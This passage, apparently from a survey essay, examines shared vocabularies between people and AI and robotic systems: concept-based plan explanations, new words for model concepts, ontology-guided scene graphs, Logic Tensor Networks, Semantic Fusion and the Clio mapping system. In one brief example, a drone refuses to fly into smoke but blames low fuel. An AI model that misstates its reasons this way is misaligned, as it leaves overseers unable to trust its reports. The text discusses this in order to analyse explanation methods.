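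The classifiers for these concepts were also more than 99% accurate, but they may not have matched what the students meant. The researchers discarded a few descriptions they could not understand and turned each of the others into a script that labelled the examples, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with the scripts. To test whether the classifiers matched the students' meaning, the researchers would have needed the students who proposed the concepts to label new game states themselves.

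### Did the explanations help people?

Sreedharan and colleagues first asked other students to choose between two explanations. For failed actions, 19 out of 20 found it more useful to learn which precondition was missing than only which action had failed. For costs, 16 out of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a list of each step's exact cost, according to the main results, but only 14 did according to the appendix. If students had chosen at random, at least 16 would have picked the explanation with concepts less than 1% of the time, and at least 14 about 6% of the time, so the evidence on costs is weaker if the appendix is right. On average, the students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

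A second study tested whether explanations helped people play the Sokoban game with the switch. Whenever a player tried an action without meeting its precondition, the game restarted and displayed an explanation. One group saw the missing concept, while the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas a trained agent would focus on, including the switch.

| Explanation | Players | Average time | Average steps |
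|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, so naming the missing condition worked better than highlighting part of the screen. But the two explanations also contained different information. "The switch is not on" almost gives away the solution, while a player who sees the switch highlighted still has to work out what to do with it. The concepts also weren't strictly the players' own, since both groups learned five concepts beforehand and were quizzed on them. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar terms for the same condition would have tested the value of the user's vocabulary more directly.

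### An approximation built beside the agent

The system builds its symbolic description separately from the process that chooses the agent's actions, and the description covers only states near the plan and the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an exact symbolic description always exists if the states and actions are finite in number, but their proof creates a separate concept for every state. That vocabulary would cause no distortion, but no user could learn it. An explanation with a vocabulary of ordinary size may have to leave out distinctions in the agent's model.

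A correct explanation can still fail to give the agent's reason for acting. The method shows that walking into the skull fails in the agent's model, but not that the agent jumped for that reason. It would give the same explanation for an agent that had copied the jump from a recording and never evaluated walking left. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model, and warn that if it doesn't, the explanation can lead people to trust it more than they should. They suggest that the method is still useful when a person and an agent are working out a better plan together, because then they only need to know why one plan is better, not how the agent arrived at it.

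The method would partly solve the problem of the drone that refused to fly into smoke but blamed low fuel. It would list "camera can see" as a missing precondition but not "has fuel", which is true in the state where the flight fails. But if a software fault had caused the refusal, the system might still give the smoke as an explanation, because in the drone's model the flight would fail anyway. Other researchers avoid this problem by making the planner itself work in named concepts.

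The method also requires a lot of labelled data. Most of the *Montezuma's Revenge* concepts needed about 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, and those for Sokoban needed roughly 200 positive examples each. Kambhampati and colleagues propose sharing this labelling work through databases of concepts for each field. For everyday words, existing object detectors may be good enough, because people mostly agree on what counts as a chair. A specialized term like "safety zone" would need examples from the people who use it.

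### When the vocabulary is too small

The search can also reveal that the user's concepts are insufficient. If the user has words for ladders and keys but not for skulls, successful steps to the left eliminate every candidate, which shows that none of the available concepts explains the failure. For costs, the system detects the same problem when the lower bounds do not exceed the cost of the plan even with every available concept in use.

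An empty list can have other causes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, classifier errors sometimes eliminated the correct precondition, which is one reason the researchers switched from strict elimination to probabilities. The user may also have the right words but need to combine them. If a door opens with either a key or a switch, successes with only the key eliminate "switch on", and successes with only the switch eliminate "has key". Adding the compound concept "has key or switch on" solves this. A computer can generate such compounds without more help from the user, but ten concepts and their negations allow 59,048 "or" combinations, and the long ones would be hard to read.

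The system can also fail to detect that the user's vocabulary lacks a necessary concept. Suppose the user has no word for the skull, but in all the sampled states the skull stands next to a torch. The system could then keep "no torch on the left" as its explanation, which would mislead the user as soon as the skull appeared away from a torch.

Once a system detects a gap, it has to obtain the missing concept. Kambhampati and colleagues note that simply asking for more concepts may produce irrelevant ones. They suggest highlighting the parts of an image that affect the decision, asking the user to name what matters there, and then testing whether the new concept explains the failure. They call the wider process vocabulary reconciliation, which also includes correcting a grounding on which the person and the machine disagree and teaching people concepts they lack.

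### Knowledge that people have no word for

Teaching is necessary if the machine's model contains useful patterns that people have no words for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, still has no name.

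People can learn at least some such concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all improved at solving such positions. But these players were among the best in the world, and chess makes it easy to compare a player's move with the program's. A fire crew learning a drone's concept of dangerous wind would have neither advantage.

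Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. In their experiments, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word. People could then use the word in ordinary instructions, for example to control the length of an answer.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can always describe a new concept at greater length with existing ones, because long descriptions are hard to use and combine. For example, people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would have trouble forming words like "houseboat". A short new word lowers the rate by shortening each message, but everyone has to learn it first. Learning it seems worthwhile for a concept that a crew will use every day, but less so for one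 that explains a single refusal.

New words would also discourage people from assuming that they already understand a machine's concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a case in which a familiar word misleads. The researchers trained a new word that made the language model Gemma give single-sentence answers, then asked the model for synonyms. One was "lack", which also influenced the model's answers, although the connection between its ordinary meaning and brevity is not obvious to people. The paper calls this a "machine-only synonym".

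### Do richer models make symbols unnecessary?

In Sun's view, explicit reasoning mainly compensates for information that a simplified model leaves out, so machines with richer models should need explicit symbols less. Autonomous vehicles that track one another in detail might not need traffic lights at a junction that only they use. But a pedestrian could not inspect the vehicles' internal models, and a traffic engineer could not check millions of changing trajectories.

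This argument challenges symbols inside the machine but supports Kambhampati and colleagues' case for symbols at the interface. It leaves open how closely the interface symbols must correspond to the machine's internal workings. Sreedharan and colleagues check their explanations against the agent's model of the task, which is more than Sun requires of an interface but less than a full account of the decision. Kambhampati and colleagues also speculate that the distinction between internal and interface symbols might eventually disappear. Some philosophers hold that language, which people developed to communicate, came to shape human thought, and constantly having to explain themselves could similarly shape how machines reason.

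*Research Agenda*, a forum post from September 2025, proposes a more ambitious approach, an automated process that would produce a powerful world model written entirely in a symbolic language that people could learn to read. As evidence that this is possible, it cites people's own world models, which it calls "autosymbolic". People understand an economy or a living body by dividing it into parts that are each simple enough to hold in working memory.

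A commenter objected that people cannot read most of what they know. If they could, a right-handed person would find it much easier to do everyday tasks with the left hand, and cyclists could explain how they balance. Native speakers use grammar correctly long before anyone teaches them the rules. The post's author replied that people can retrieve and reason with concepts such as "cat" and "tree", and that this readable part of the human world model includes all of science and technology. The commenter answered that science accumulates through steps people can explain to one another, but that individual steps often depend on intuitions they cannot explain, such as a sense of which research is promising.

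The commenter also guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a world model extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6 if it were as readable as a person's own. The guess illustrates that a readable model can be valuable and still lose to an unreadable competitor. The post allows for some unreadable parts, since its standard is a model that is "symbolic enough", meaning as understandable to people as their own.

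Cycling seems to be a good counterexample to the claim that people's world models are fully symbolic, but it does not weaken the case for a symbolic interface. A cyclist can say "I swerved to avoid a pothole" without being able to describe each correction of the handlebars, and a robot's user often needs only this kind of explanation. Words are less adequate when the details of a movement matter for safety. When a robot helps a patient to stand, for example, checking its grip would require force measurements as well as an explanation.

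Kambhampati and colleagues describe two systems that combine symbols with tacit skills. In EXPAND, a person judges an agent's actions as good or bad and names the objects that matter. A detector finds those objects in the image, and the agent continues to learn from pixels. In SERLfD, a person demonstrates a task to a robot without having to describe the movement in words, and the system infers which named goals and waypoints the demonstration was meant to show.

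### Does a shared vocabulary improve teamwork?

The idea that an agent should be explained in its user's own concepts comes largely from research on human teams. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that decades of such research have linked better shared mental models (a common understanding of the task and each member's role) to better performance. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists less miscommunication and better coordination among the benefits of such models for teams that include machines. But a shared mental model involves much more than shared words, so these findings do not isolate the effect of vocabulary.

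*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) came closer by letting people and an AI model develop shared names for puzzle pieces. The experiment paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, now an old model. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had to recreate it from 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. They communicated by text, and the AI was the helper in half of the pairs. The same four pieces returned in all four puzzles, so a pair could agree on a name like "the spiral" and reuse it. In older studies of human pairs, such names made conversations shorter and reduced the need for clarification.

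The pairs did not become significantly more accurate from one puzzle to the next, but they solved significantly more puzzles when the helper received snapshots of the worker's progress. The experiment varied this shared view but not the vocabulary, so it does not measure how much shared words contribute. Poelitz and colleagues also caution that when a person and an AI start using the same expressions, the AI may only be repeating words, without any common understanding of the task.

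The benefit of the shared view is consistent with what happened at Yarnell Hill, where the listeners knew the crew's terms but could not see where the crew was going.

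## An ontology that names the places on a robot's map

At Yarnell Hill, the listeners knew the crew's words but not which places they referred to. A robot's map can record which place each name refers to. Many navigation maps contain only geometry, such as which space is free and which is blocked. A 3D scene graph also names objects and regions, so a person can send a robot to "the beach" instead of to a pair of coordinates, and can check on the map which area the name covers.

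### From surfaces to regions

Speranzon describes five layers. The bottom one is a mesh, a surface of small triangles that covers everything the sensors have detected and carries labels such as "sand" or "wall". The second layer contains objects and moving agents, such as cars and people. The third consists of places, which are points in free space, with lines joining those the robot can travel between directly. The fourth groups places into rooms or, outdoors, into subregions, and the fifth groups these into buildings or larger regions. Links between layers record what contains what, so a robot looking for a cup in the kitchen can ignore the places in every other room.

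The upper layers are very compact. One outdoor map discussed below has about 11,000 places. Labeling each place with one of 15 region names takes at most 3.9 bits, so the names for the whole map fit in less than six kilobytes.

But someone has to choose the names. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) notes that building a scene graph requires an ontology that specifies how to construct each layer and which attributes its parts can have. Writing one is fairly easy for a house, where walls separate the rooms and most rooms have familiar names. It is harder outdoors, where boundaries are vaguer, settings vary much more, and there is little labelled data from which a network could learn the regions.

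### Asking what distinguishes a bathroom

Strader, Hughes, Speranzon and colleagues (2024), in *Indoor and Outdoor 3D Scene Graph Generation via Language-Enabled Spatial Ontologies*, used a large language model to build part of a spatial ontology. The ontology has low-level concepts for things the mesh can show, such as "sand" or "sink", and high-level concepts for kinds of region, such as "beach" or "kitchen". A link between two concepts means that the first is located in the second. The language model receives lists of concepts and chooses only the links between them.

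The researchers compared two ways of getting these links. The first, text scoring, measures the probability that the language model assigns to a sentence like "sink is often found in kitchen" for every possible pair. It converts the scores for each low-level concept into weights that add up to 1 across all regions, then keeps the heaviest links until their total weight exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, "shower" would keep one link if its weight for "bathroom" were 0.9, while "wall" would keep six if its weight were 0.1 for each of ten rooms.

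In the second method, text completion, the researchers ask the model which items on the low-level list best distinguish a given region from the others. The model's answers vary, so they repeat each question and keep a fixed number of links per region. If an answer includes concepts that are not on the list, they ask again and tell the model not to use them.

Text completion works better because common things are often uninformative. A bathroom is more likely to contain a wall than a shower, but so is every other room. In information bottleneck terms, where Y is the type of room, a label that appears in every room carries zero bits about Y. Such labels are good answers to "what is found in a bathroom?" but not to "what distinguishes a bathroom?"

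The table compares the two methods indoors, with three links per region for text completion. "Map accuracy" is the percentage of places that the trained network labels with the correct region name.

| | Text scoring | Text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Links that people also considered likely | 77% | 100% |
| Share of people's likely links that it found | 95% | 40% |
| Map accuracy, ontology only | 12.1% | 23.1% |
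| Map accuracy, ontology and 0.1% of labels | 16.7% | 25.1% |
| Map accuracy, ontology and all labels | 52.7% | 52.9% |

Text scoring agreed with people on 81% of the 38 pairs they judged, and text completion on only 65%, yet text scoring produced the worse map. People had rated how likely one thing is to be found in another, which is also what text scoring estimates, so its closer agreement with them is not very surprising. The perfect score for text completion also comes from a small sample, since it found 40% of the 22 pairs that people rated as likely, or about nine links.

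### Training with partly true rules

Strader and colleagues use the links to train a neural network that labels the places on the map. For each place, the network takes the place's position, the mesh labels around it and information from neighbouring places, and assigns a probability to each region name. The training uses Logic Tensor Networks, a method for adding logical rules to neural networks.

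*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a logic in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1. Each predicate has a classifier, which can be a neural network, that returns such a value instead of true or false. A rule with exceptions, such as "every kitchen contains a sink", can then be mostly true. Intermediate values also let a training algorithm improve the network gradually, because a small change in the network produces a small change in the truth of a rule.

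Strader and colleagues use two rules, or axioms. The first is that the network should give each labelled place its correct name, and the rule's truth value for a place is the probability the network assigns to that name. The second, which needs no labels, is that if the ontology links the things near a place to any regions, the network's prediction should resemble those regions.

Suppose a place has ten mesh points around it: six labelled "sand", two "car" and two "person". The ontology links "sand" to "beach" and "car" to both "parking lot" and "road", but has no link for "person". Each label splits its share equally among its linked regions, so the evidence is 0.6 for beach, 0.1 for parking lot and 0.1 for road. The total, 0.8, is the truth value of the "if" part. If the network currently gives these regions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the truth value of the "then" part is

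(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.35

To combine the two parts, Strader and colleagues use the Goguen implication, one of many that van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) analyse in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. "If a then c" has a truth value of 1 when a is no greater than c, and c/a otherwise. Here the value is 0.35/0.8, or 0.44. If the network raises its probability for beach to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.05, the value rises to 0.69, so training pushes the network in that direction. Complete certainty about the beach would give only 0.75, because the cars are evidence for something else.

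The axiom applies to all places, so the method has to combine their truth values a₁ to aₙ into one:

truth of "for all" = 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more weight to the places where the rule fails. If the rule has a truth value of 0.9 at three places and 0.1 at a fourth, the average is 0.70, but with p = 4, the setting for the ontology axiom, the result is 0.36. Training minimizes the loss, which is 1 minus the combined truth value of the axioms. If this were the only axiom, the loss would be 0.64.

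People can read these axioms as sentences, but the arithmetic doesn't always match what the sentences mean. In ordinary logic, "if a then c" is equivalent to "if not c, then not a". But with the values from the beach example, 0.8 for a and 0.35 for c, the first has a truth value of 0.44 and the second 0.31. Van Krieken and colleagues found that the operator combinations that improved learning most did not follow the usual logical laws. Training therefore doesn't enforce quite the same rule that a reviewer approves by reading the axiom.

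### How much the ontology helped

The researchers tested the method on Matterport3D, a dataset of 90 indoor scenes, and on two outdoor sites. A wheeled robot recorded roads, fields and buildings at West Point in New York, and a person with a hand-held sensor recorded a beach and a car park at Castle Island in Boston.

With 0.1% of the training labels, adding the ontology raised indoor accuracy from 12.3% to 25.1% and average outdoor accuracy from 29.0% to 37.2%. Most of the indoor accuracy came from the ontology, which reached 23.1% without any labels. The ontology made no significant difference at Castle Island, because few of the low-level concepts there distinguished one region from another.

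With all the indoor labels, the network reached 52.9% accuracy, and networks trained without the ontology did about as well. Speranzon's slides call the effect of using 10 to 1,000 times less labelled data "graceful degradation". This is fair for the first tenfold cut, which did not reduce accuracy. A thousandfold cut reduced accuracy by more than half, and the resulting network misnamed three places out of four, too many for a robot to follow orders that refer to places by name.

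The ontology can also supply names for which the network has seen no examples. The researchers removed all labels for six kinds of room, including kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, but kept these names in the ontology. When trained on all the remaining labels, the network reached 32.5% accuracy with the ontology and 24.7% with the label axiom alone. These figures cover all rooms, so they don't show how often the network recognized a kitchen. Without an example of a kitchen, though, a network can still learn from the ontology that a place near a sink is probably a kitchen.

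Strader and colleagues use the axioms only in training, so the finished network is the same size and runs at the same speed as one trained without them. On an ordinary processor, the network took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds on average to name all the places in a scene.

### How a bad link affects the map

The results depended heavily on the exact links. When the researchers asked for four distinguishing items per room instead of three, the accuracy of the network trained only on the ontology fell from 23.1% to 2.7%, worse than picking one of the 31 room names at random. Yet the larger ontology agreed slightly better with people's judgements. The researchers chose the number of links that gave the highest accuracy on the test data, so their main results are probably somewhat optimistic. A team mapping a new site would have no test labels for checking whether a fourth link reduced accuracy.

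Writing the links by hand did not reliably give better results than generating them with a language model. A handmade ontology reached 27.7% indoors, ahead of every generated version. It also reached 27.7% at West Point, but the best generated version there reached 42.7%.

Some errors start in the low-level vocabulary. The network called one lounge a bedroom because it contained a day-bed, which the dataset labels as "bed". Inferring "bedroom" from "bed" was reasonable, but the label had already removed the distinction between a day-bed and an ordinary bed.

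Missing links can do harm too. If nothing near a place has a link, both parts of the ontology axiom are 0 and the axiom counts as true whatever the network predicts, so the ontology has no influence. That is fairly harmless. But if only the link from "sand" to "beach" were missing in the earlier example, the two cars would be the only evidence left, and training would push the network towards labelling a sandy place "parking lot" or "road".

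A mission may also need concepts that a language model's common sense doesn't supply. At Castle Island, the network often confused "backshore" with "beach". The backshore is the part of a beach above the normal high-tide line, so the mistake hardly matters to someone looking for sand, but it does to a crew deciding where to leave equipment overnight. For a fire crew, the same sand might be part of a safety zone, depending on the height of the flames nearby. General facts about what beaches contain can't determine that, so the mission would have to supply the concept and its rule. It could do so because the method accepts any list of concepts.

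More recent systems avoid a fixed list of regions. For each place, *FOUND-IT* (Maggio, Gorlo et al., 2026) stores a numerical summary of the camera images that show it. When a user types "kitchen" or "parking lot", the system returns the places whose summaries best match the phrase. A living room with a play corner can therefore be one region or two, depending on the request. Designers do not need to predict which words people will use, but the system lacks an ontology's explicit links, so a reviewer can inspect the places it returns but not a definition of "parking lot".

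Naming outdoor regions remains difficult even with recent vision-language models. *Open-Set 3D Scene Graphs for Field Robotics* (Samuelson, Slade and Mangelson, 2026) tested a system that uses them on data from five outdoor routes, including a campground and a marina. Its average F1 score for regions was about 0.36, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false detections lower the score. The system did better at guiding a simulated search for objects, succeeding about 70% of the time.

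### Rules or data, and when to use them

One question that Speranzon's talk leaves open about this work is when to define a concept by rules and when to learn it from data. Some concepts are easy to define by their relations to other concepts, while others are easier to define by examples. "Kitchen" seems to belong to the first group and "backshore" to the second, since sand lies on both sides of the tide line. The consequences of an error matter too. A safety zone has a published rule that a crew can check, and learning the concept from photographs would lose this advantage even if the network were usually right.

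Speranzon also asks whether the robot should keep the rules at run time. The axioms influence the network during training but do not constrain it afterwards, so it can label a place with a bed and no sink as a kitchen. A monitor could compare each prediction with the ontology and report conflicts, but it could not determine whether the network or the ontology was wrong. It also would not have caught the day-bed error, because the ontology supported the wrong answer.

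Enforcing every rule of a large ontology during training may be impractical. Speranzon suggests training with some of the rules and using the rest to reason about the finished map. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which deals with business processes, discards some rules instead. But a rule that doesn't help with training may still be useful for checking the map.

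### Checking what enters a team's memory

*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) uses an ontology at run time to protect information that a team of machines shares. Each agent has a "slice" of the ontology, which lists the kinds of facts it may read and write. A search drone's slice might include survivors and zones but not the bids that rescue vehicles make for tasks. When an agent wants to add a fact, it first checks the update against the ontology, and nothing changes if the update is invalid. If the update is valid, the agent stores it and notifies the agents whose slices include the affected items. Those agents then fetch the update and check it again.

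Semantic Fusion's ontology needs rules without exceptions, such as that a survivor's status must be either "detected" or "none". The ontology on the robot's map includes tendencies such as "kitchens contain sinks", which would exclude some real kitchens if enforced as a rule. As long as updates follow its rules, Semantic Fusion doesn't restrict how an agent arrives at them, so even an unpredictable neural network can supply them.

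Zaichyk proves that if messages arrive reliably and agents apply them in order, each agent's memory goes through the same changes as its slice of the shared memory, possibly with a delay. Engineers can then verify some safety rules one agent at a time instead of testing every combination of machines, which Zaichyk's *Building Trustworthy Coordination in Decentralized Autonomous Systems* describes as infeasible for large systems from several vendors. The proof only covers rules whose terms all fall within one agent's slice. To check "never drop water where a crew is working", for example, one agent's slice must include both water drops and crews.

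Wider slices make more such rules checkable but increase the number of messages. In a test with 200 agents, an update took 201 messages when every slice covered all the shared items and about 21 when each covered a random tenth of them. Narrow slices also make it harder to recover from a missed message, because an agent catches up when it receives a later update to the same item, and fewer updates reach an agent with a narrow slice.

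The main simulation had 250 agents on a search-and-rescue mission: 50 searched for survivors, 100 relayed communications and 100 carried out rescues. They made 11,325 updates, and no invalid one entered the shared memory, even after Zaichyk removed two agents partway through. But the agents' scripts produced only valid updates, and the only invalid ones were three that Zaichyk inserted on purpose. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the check would handle the many kinds of errors a learned system can make.

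Zaichyk calculates that if three agents each wrongly accept 2% of invalid updates, all three will accept the same invalid update eight times in a million. The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. Agents that run the same software with the same ontology are likely to make the same mistakes, so the true rate could be close to 2%.

A more basic limitation is that an update can satisfy the ontology and still be false. The simulated world contained no survivors, but each search agent had a 30% chance of reporting one in every zone it visited, and rescuers responded to these reports. The shared memory stayed consistent even though the reports were false. Like the drones' behavioural contracts, the ontology constrains the symbols but does not check whether they match the world. Zaichyk states that the guarantees cover whether the memory obeys the ontology, not how well the agents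 perform.

### Standard vocabularies

The agents in Semantic Fusion can share a memory because they all start with the same ontology. Machines from different manufacturers need an outside standard. The IEEE, an engineering association, publishes a core ontology for robotics that defines terms such as "robot", "robot group" and "robotic environment". Armed forces use standard map symbols whose frame shape shows whether a unit is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti (2025), in *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs*, treat a common model of this kind as one of three requirements for mutual understanding, along with a way to exchange information and rules that govern the exchange.

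Standard symbols can also make a machine's output faster to read. Nias, Baddol and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts*, propose a system that converts a language model's advice into standard operational symbols, using fixed rules and limits on confidence. It keeps the original text so a commander can look up details the symbols omit.

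Two machines can share a standard and still apply its terms to different things. van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) designed a language for teams of people and machines in which every message names the ontology that defines its terms. A soldier's request for a list of vehicles, for example, can specify a military ontology, so the robot uses that ontology's definition of "vehicle". Each machine also needs "semantic anchors", which connect the terms to its internal workings, and a neural network needs different anchors from a rule-based program. If one robot's anchor for "vehicle" misses burnt-out cars and another's includes them, their lists will differ even though both robots use the same definition.

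## Clio: a robot map whose objects depend on the task list

Robots that share a definition of "vehicle" still have to decide how finely to divide what they see. A map can show a parked car as one object or as several, such as doors, wheels and a fuel cap. In *Clio*, Maggio, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue that the right division depends on what the robot has to do. A robot that moves a piano can treat it as one object, but one that plays it needs the keys as separate objects, and one that tunes it also needs the strings and tuning pins.

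Earlier systems that could map any kind of object usually merged two pieces of a scene if their similarity passed a threshold, which a person had to tune. Clio, a mapping system from MIT, instead takes a list of plain-language tasks, such as "get notebooks" or "move the printer", before the robot starts. This makes it an application of the information bottleneck, where X is the set of small pieces the robot can distinguish, X̃ is the set of objects on its map, and Y is the task list.

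### From fragments to objects

Clio starts by dividing the scene too finely, so a single notebook may become several pieces. A segmentation network splits each camera image into pieces without naming them. Clio then tracks the pieces from image to image and uses depth measurements to place them in three dimensions. The paper calls these three-dimensional pieces primitives.

Next, Clio scores each primitive against each task using CLIP, a neural network that converts images and phrases into vectors. The vectors for a picture of a notebook and the phrase "get notebooks" should point in similar directions. Clio also adds a "null task" with a fixed score of 0.23. A primitive that scores below this on every real task counts as background. For the others, Clio keeps only the few best-scoring tasks, gives the best of them extra weight, and scales the scores to add up to 1. It treats the scaled scores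 as the probabilities p(y|x) that the bottleneck requires.

The extra weight matters because CLIP's scores lie close together. Suppose a red notebook scores 0.30 for "get the red notebook" and 0.25 for "get the blue notebook". Scaled to sum to 1 without the extra weight, these scores become 0.55 and 0.45, which hardly separates the tasks. If Clio keeps two tasks and doubles the better score before scaling, they become 0.71 and 0.29. If a blue notebook has the same scores reversed, the doubling makes the penalty for merging the two notebooks about 20 times as large.

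Finally, Clio merges neighbouring primitives, meaning those whose bounding boxes overlap. At each step it chooses the pair with the lowest cost:

d = (pᵢ + pⱼ) × JS[p(y|i), p(y|j)]

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the weights of the two pieces. Primitives start with equal weights that add up to 1, and a merged piece has the combined weight of its parts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two pieces differ in their relevance to the tasks. It equals the entropy of their combined relevance minus the weighted average of their separate entropies, so it is zero when both pieces are relevant to the same tasks in the same proportions. Slonim and Tishby (1999) devised this merging procedure in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck* and showed that d is exactly the information about Y that the merge destroys.

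### Merging two notebooks

In a simple example, a red notebook and a blue one are each a single primitive with a weight of 0.1. If the only relevant task is "get notebooks", both have a relevance of 1 to it. The divergence is zero, so Clio can merge them into one object without losing information about the task.

Now replace that task with one for the red notebook and one for the blue. Suppose the red notebook's relevance to the two tasks is (0.8, 0.2) and the blue one's is (0.2, 0.8). Each of these distributions has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. The divergence is therefore 0.278 bits, and the cost is

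d = (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.278 = 0.056 bits

Whether Clio merges the notebooks anyway depends on the stopping rule, which compares the cost of a merge with all the information that the original primitives carried about the tasks:

δ = d / I(X; Y)

Clio stops merging when δ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scene contains eight other primitives, all background, which can merge with one another without losing any information about the tasks. The ten primitives carry 0.778 bits about the tasks, and merging the notebooks would lose about 7% of that information. With a threshold of 5%, Clio would stop at three clusters: the red notebook, the blue notebook and the background. With a threshold of 10%, it would merge the notebooks and then stop, because merging them with the background would lose the other 93%.

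The granularity therefore depends on the designer's choices as well as the task list. Clio replaces a threshold on visual similarity with one on lost information. The new threshold has a clearer meaning, but a designer still has to choose it, along with the null task's score and the weighting of the best tasks.

The procedure is also greedy. It always makes the merge that loses the least information and never undoes one, so it can miss a better grouping. It can still compress well, as Slonim and Tishby found when they clustered 5,765 words from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about religion, to preserve information about which group a word came from. Fifty clusters kept about 99.9% of this information, and six kept about 90%.

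The main difficulty for a robot is that the map keeps growing. Primitives in separate parts of a scene can never merge, so when new images arrive, Clio recalculates only the connected groups of primitives that have changed. This makes it fast enough to run on a laptop while the robot explores.

### Fewer objects, better retrieval

Maggio and colleagues tested Clio in a cubicle, an office and an apartment, where they had drawn boxes around the 79 objects that the tasks required. They chose tasks for which the right objects were unambiguous. Under the strict criterion, Clio found an object only if Clio's box and the drawn box each contained the other's center. Recall is the share of the drawn objects that Clio found. Precision is the share of correct objects among all those that scored nearly as high as the best match for a task, and F1 combines precision and recall.

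The table compares the primitives with the objects that Clio formed in real time.

| | Primitives | F1 | Recall | Merged objects | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubicle | 1,070 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 92 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Office | 1,883 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 49 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Apartment | 1,694 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 99 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

In every scene, merging removed more than 90% of the items on the map and at least doubled the F1 score. It also added little time. In the cubicle, Clio took 0.30 seconds per image, compared with 0.28 for building the primitives alone.

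In the cubicle, Clio represented a pile of condiment packets as one object when the task list included "get condiment packets". When the list had separate tasks for hot sauce and mustard, Clio divided the pile by type of sauce.

Merging helped less in the office. Many objects there, such as staplers and a bike helmet, were already single primitives, and recall fell from 0.70 to 0.55. F1 rose only because precision increased from 0.18 to 0.65. In the apartment, real-time merging left recall unchanged, while a version of Clio that merged only once it had the whole scene raised it to 0.52. The real-time version sometimes skips images to keep up with the camera, which may explain part of the difference.

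Some of the improvement comes from ignoring irrelevant things, which doesn't require merging. To measure this, the researchers took maps from two other systems and removed every object that matched no task. In the cubicle, the better of the two, ConceptGraphs, improved from an F1 of 0.25 to 0.41, still well below Clio's 0.62. But when the researchers switched to a larger CLIP model, filtered ConceptGraphs beat Clio by 0.49 to 0.41 in the cubicle and by 0.27 to 0.23 in the apartment. With that model, they ran only the version of Clio that waits for the whole scene. The benefit of task-driven merging thus depends on how well the underlying network scores relevance.

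### How can merging improve accuracy?

The 92 objects served the tasks better than the 1,070 primitives they were merged from. This may seem odd, because merging can only preserve or lose information about the tasks, as measured by the information bottleneck.

This happens because the F1 score measures how well the pieces match whole objects, which the bottleneck does not measure. A corner of a notebook may be highly relevant to "get notebooks", but its center is not the notebook's center, so it fails the strict test. The notebook's other fragments are almost as relevant, and each one that fails lowers the precision. Merging solves both problems by adding the assumption, absent from the relevance scores, that overlapping pieces serving the same task belong to one object. The people who drew the boxes usually saw the scene this way too.

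Efficiency and fidelity to the task could improve together because the fragmented map was poor in both respects. Identifying one of 1,070 fragments takes about 10 bits, compared with 6.5 for one of 92 objects, and many of the extra distinctions were between parts of the same object. This is compatible with rate-distortion theory, which describes a trade-off only for the best possible codes. The trade-off returns once the useless distinctions are gone. For example, if the robot has separate tasks for the two notebooks, merging them makes the map smaller but less useful.

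The assumption about overlapping pieces can also be wrong. Maggio and colleagues give the example of setting a table. A fork and a knife may be equally relevant to this task, so Clio can merge them with little or no loss of task information, although the robot has to put them in different places. The bottleneck preserves information about which task an object serves, but setting a table also requires knowing each object's role.

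### Twenty-one attempts to pick something up

The researchers also tested Clio on a Spot robot with an arm. In each of seven trials, they steered the robot around two room-like areas while it built a map, then asked it to fetch three objects from a set that included a snorkel, a backpack, a measuring tape and a rope toy for dogs.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Picked up the object at the first try | 8 |
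| Picked it up after further tries | 3 |
| Identified the object correctly but could not grasp it | 4 |
| Stopped where the object was out of view | 3 |
| Aimed at the wrong point in the camera image | 2 |
| Selected the wrong object on the map | 1 |

The robot succeeded in 11 of 21 attempts, or 52%, although the paper's text gives 57%. Most of the failures happened after Clio had selected the right object, which it did in 20 of the attempts. But a snorkel or a backpack is a distinctive, separate item that a system could probably find without adjusting its granularity to the task. The trials show that a robot can build and use such a map in real time. The piles in the cubicle are a better test of whether the task list produces the right objects.

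### Objects without names

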